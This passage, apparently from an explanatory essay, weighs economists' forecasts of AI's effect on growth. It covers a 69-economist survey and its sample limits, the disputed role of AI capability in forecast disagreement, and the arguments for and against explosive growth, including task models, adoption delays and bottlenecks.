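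The sample is small, with only 69 economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, describes them as "leading economists", but only two came from the survey's group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference.

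Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts remains when everyone assumes the same AI progress, so it concerns what capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, who compiled *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), had argued instead that economists mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. But the scenarios in Karger and colleagues' study describe AI only up to 2030, so some of the remaining disagreement about the late 2040s could still be about how much AI improves after that.

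### The best replies

Supporters of explosive growth can question why economists expect such capable AI to have so little effect. The economists' median forecasts put 2050 GDP 25% higher under rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. In the task model with σ at 0.5, automating a tenth of tasks would raise output that much. Slow adoption alone is a weak explanation, because by the late 2040s, 15 to 20 years would have passed since AI surpassed people at most tasks. Aghion and Bunel put the delay for electricity at about thirty years, so most of the benefit should be close by then. Supporters can also object to Acemoglu's method, which takes today's tasks and cost savings as given and so produces the same forecast however capable AI becomes.

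Macroeconomists can reply that the case for explosive growth starts by assuming the hardest step, AI that can replace people at nearly everything, including physical work, at a low price. It then applies equations that fit economies growing by a few per cent a year to growth ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this extrapolation, and their $15,000 figure leaves out the cost of robots. A bottleneck also does not have to last forever to prevent explosive growth. If world output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, it would grow by about 12% a year on average, far faster than today but well short of explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that most of the growth would come with the last tasks, but that holds only if AI eventually does every task.

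Economists are on both sides of this argument. Jones and Tonetti's projections include both a small rise in growth and a singularity. Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have each worked on models of explosive growth, also co-wrote the 2026 survey. In that survey, people disagreed more within each group than between groups.
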